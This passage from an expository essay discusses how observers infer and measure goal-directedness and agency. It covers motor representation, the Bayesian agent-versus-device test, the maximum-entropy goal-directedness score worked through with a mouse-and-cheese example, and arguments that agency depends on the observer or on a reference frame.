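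The infants could do all this without thinking that the circle *has* a goal. Sinigaglia and Butterfill (2016), in *Motor Representation in Goal Ascription*, distinguish two ways of identifying a goal. In the first, an observer represents an action, an outcome, and the fact that the action is directed at that outcome. In the second, something in the observer reliably picks out the outcome the action is directed at, without representing that the action is directed at it. They call the second *capturing* the relation between action and outcome, and cite the 1995 experiment as an example of research that mostly tests for it.

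Sinigaglia and Butterfill suggest how the brain might infer a goal when someone watches a hand reach for a box. The observer's motor system represents the outcome of grasping the box, much as it would if she were reaching herself, and this produces expectations about how the hand will move. They conjecture that the representation weakens if the hand doesn't move as expected, so the outcome that remains represented is likely to be the real goal. To support the first part of this account, they cite experiments in which observers' eyes jumped to the target of a grasp before the hand arrived. Temporarily interfering with the observers' own motor abilities disrupted these eye movements.

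This process resembles Dennett's method, since it keeps the outcome that best predicts the movement. But according to Sinigaglia and Butterfill, motor representations can't by themselves amount to the thought that someone has a goal, because they don't represent intentions or functions. We also can't infer what goals are from how we recognise them, as Okasha argued against Nagel. The psychology does suggest that people compare movements with what an efficient agent would do in those surroundings, rather than just noticing that something keeps reaching the same place.

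### Agent or device

Inverse planning helps an observer to find out which goal an agent has, but it assumes that there is an agent. Orseau and colleagues wanted to test that assumption as well. They compare two hypotheses about a system. If it is a *device*, it responds to its inputs in some regular way. If it is an *agent*, it chooses actions that help it to achieve a goal, though not always perfectly. Each hypothesis is really a large family, so they average over its members to find how probable it makes the observed behaviour. If the two families start out equally likely, then

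P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depended only on its last move and what was in front of it, while an agent was trying to reach one of the balloons. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

| What the triangle did | Favoured hypothesis | Odds |
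|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The third row shows that an inefficient route can still be strong evidence of a goal. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so a system that responded only to what was in front of it would be unlikely to get there.

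The results depend heavily on which hypotheses the observer includes. In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, turned back before reaching it and went to the green one. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, the odds are about a trillion to 1 in favor of a device. If it can change its mind, as Baker and colleagues had suggested people do, the odds are about 700 trillion to 1 in favor of an agent. Random movement counts as the work of a device only because there was no third option. The triangle that ran in circles might have been trying to do just that, but the observer's hypotheses didn't include that goal.

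Longer lists create a different problem. In the most general version of the theory, a device can be any computer program, and longer programs start out less likely. One such program contains a planner and a goal, so it behaves exactly like an agent and takes only a fixed number of extra bits to describe. Even a long record of behaviour could then favour the agent hypothesis by no more than a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. This is a reasonable way to account for the work a goal saves an observer, but it makes the answer depend on how much computing time the observer is willing to use.

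Orseau and colleagues accept this, and describe the result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge. For example, if two observers watch the same *Portia* spider, one who has never thought of the rule about horizontal lines will conclude that the spider plans its detours, while one who has thought of it will be much less sure.

### How much better than chance

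MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett but compare the goal hypothesis with chance, not with a device. Their measure is called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. To apply it, an observer first chooses a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is. She then goes through three steps:

1. She imagines agents of every level of competence at achieving that utility. Each agent chooses as randomly as its level of competence allows, so that she doesn't assume anything else about it.
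2. She finds the imagined agent whose choices best predict those of the real system.
3. She calculates how much better its predictions are than those of someone who thinks that every option is equally likely.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, there is cheese on one side, and the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time. The best model is an agent that does so with a probability of 0.9. We score a prediction by the logarithm of the probability that it gave to what actually happened. On average, the model scores

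0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.47

Someone who gives each side a probability of 0.5 scores log₂ 0.5 = −1. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.53 bits per choice. A mouse that goes to the cheese half the time scores 0, and one that always goes there scores 1. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their example, a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, scores 0.19 in their units, or 0.28 bits.

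With two options, the score is 1 − H(*p*), where H is the function we used for the noisy bars, so it is the number of bits we save per choice by describing the mouse as trying to get cheese. Recording 900 of its choices one by one takes 900 bits, but recording only the exceptions takes about 422. In this simple case, the score measures how much of a real pattern, in Dennett's sense, there is in the mouse's choices.

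Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and a system always scores 0 for outcomes it can't affect. The maximum score grows with the number of choices. Ten perfect choices between two options can score 10 bits, so a high total may only mean that the task was long. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.53, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

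Beating chance is a much easier test than beating the best rival explanation. If we treat rolling left or right as a choice, the marble gets a perfect score because it always rolls in the direction that takes it to the bottom. To exclude it, we could add a requirement from *Discovering Agents* that an agent would adapt if its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the ideal size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe, but it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider. Similarly, the marble stops at a ridge even when rolling over it would lead to the bottom.

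The measure also can't always pick out the right goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect one outcome only through another, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one, when we consider every possible utility function for each. For example, if a falcon's hunting affects its chicks only through what it catches, the falcon must score at least as high for catching prey as for feeding its chicks, even if it hunts entirely for their sake. Choosing the goal with the highest score would therefore systematically favour means over ends.

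In one of their experiments, an agent had to cross a windy grid to a goal region without falling off a cliff. They widened the region from one square to four and measured the best possible agent for each width. Its score for reaching the region fell as the region grew, because success became easier and so was weaker evidence that the agent was trying. When they instead looked for the utility function that best fitted the agent's behavior, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest squares of the region and so appeared to want only those.

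The limitations that MacDermott and colleagues list explain some of these results. The score depends heavily on which outcomes the observer measures. If a system's own actions count as outcomes, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because its goal could be to do exactly that. The score also applies only to the conditions tested, so a goal that accompanies the true one can score equally well until conditions change. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of how much evidence for a goal a given set of outcomes provides, and warn that a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal.

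### An argument that no measure is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. We can set out their main reasons as five premises:

1. Measures based on behaviour give the wrong results when a system can't affect whether it reaches its goal.
2. We can't specify a goal precisely enough to distinguish it from all the similar ones.
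3. The calculations become unmanageable when several agents respond to one another.
4. Looking inside a system doesn't solve these problems, because different inner states can produce the same goal, and a goal can depend partly on the system's surroundings.
5. If goals are whatever best predicts behaviour, several different interpretations of a system can be equally good.

They conclude that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

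If a mouse wants cheese but is in a grid that has none, or one where it will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes, its behaviour can't be distinguished from random wandering. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every mouse in these grids a score of 0. That is the right result if the score measures evidence, since neither grid provides any. It would be wrong only if 0 meant that the mouse didn't want cheese. The remedy is to test the mouse somewhere else, as we would with the cat at the mousehole. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves think such problems are easy to fix.

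Their worry about specifying goals is more serious. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and a tennis player might want to win or to win by a certain margin. This is the problem with step 4 again. But many of these descriptions predict different behaviour, so we can test them by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand. Where no test could separate two descriptions, there may be no fact about which is right. That wouldn't make every other question about the mouse's goals subjective, just as Everest is objectively higher than Ben Nevis even though people can't agree exactly where a mountain ends.

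Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse to show how quickly the calculations grow. If the two are competing, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing. The work needed to solve such problems can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. But a quantity can be hard to calculate without depending on the observer. For example, nobody knows whether White can force a win from the opening position in chess, but the answer isn't a matter of opinion. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it doesn't exist.

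To support their case against looking inside, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained other networks to identify each network's task from its raw weights, but these did no better than chance. They infer that goals aren't directly encoded in the weights, although they allow that the detecting networks may have been at fault. But they could probably have found out which task a network had learned by testing it on examples from both. If so, the networks differed objectively, and Rajcic and Søgaard should have looked for the difference in the networks' behavior rather than in their raw weights.

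Their point about surroundings is better. A mouse may be aware only of looking for something yellow when it is really after cheese, so nothing inside the mouse would completely reveal its goal. This is a reason to study the mouse together with its surroundings, but it doesn't make the goal depend on who is studying them.

Dennett accepts the remaining claim, that several interpretations can be equally good. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the score describes a relation between a system and a model, but a relation can be objective, as when a key fits a lock. Once we choose the utility function and the options, a mouse that goes to the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits no matter who does the calculation.

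The reply assumes that we have made those choices, and someone might object that the choices depend on the observer. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a general argument of this kind in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They say that to decide whether something is an agent, we have to choose where its boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. They call these choices together a *reference frame* and regard them as arbitrary. Without some principle for excluding silly goals, we could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

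*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of a perspective and not of the system. That doesn't follow, since a car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but its measured speed in a given frame isn't up to the observer. The comparison is limited, because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, whereas Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically. They do suggest that we could choose between frames by how well each helps us predict and explain, which would mean the choice isn't arbitrary.

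If the cheese has always been on the left, an observer could conclude either that the mouse wants cheese or that it wants to go left. We can separate the two interpretations by moving the cheese, as researchers did with the coin in CoinRun. If the mouse follows the cheese wherever we put it, Rajcic and Søgaard would be wrong to say that we cannot determine by measurement which of the two goals it has. They would be right about a mouse for which both interpretations predicted its behavior equally well however we changed its surroundings or its brain, and we might eventually find such a mouse.
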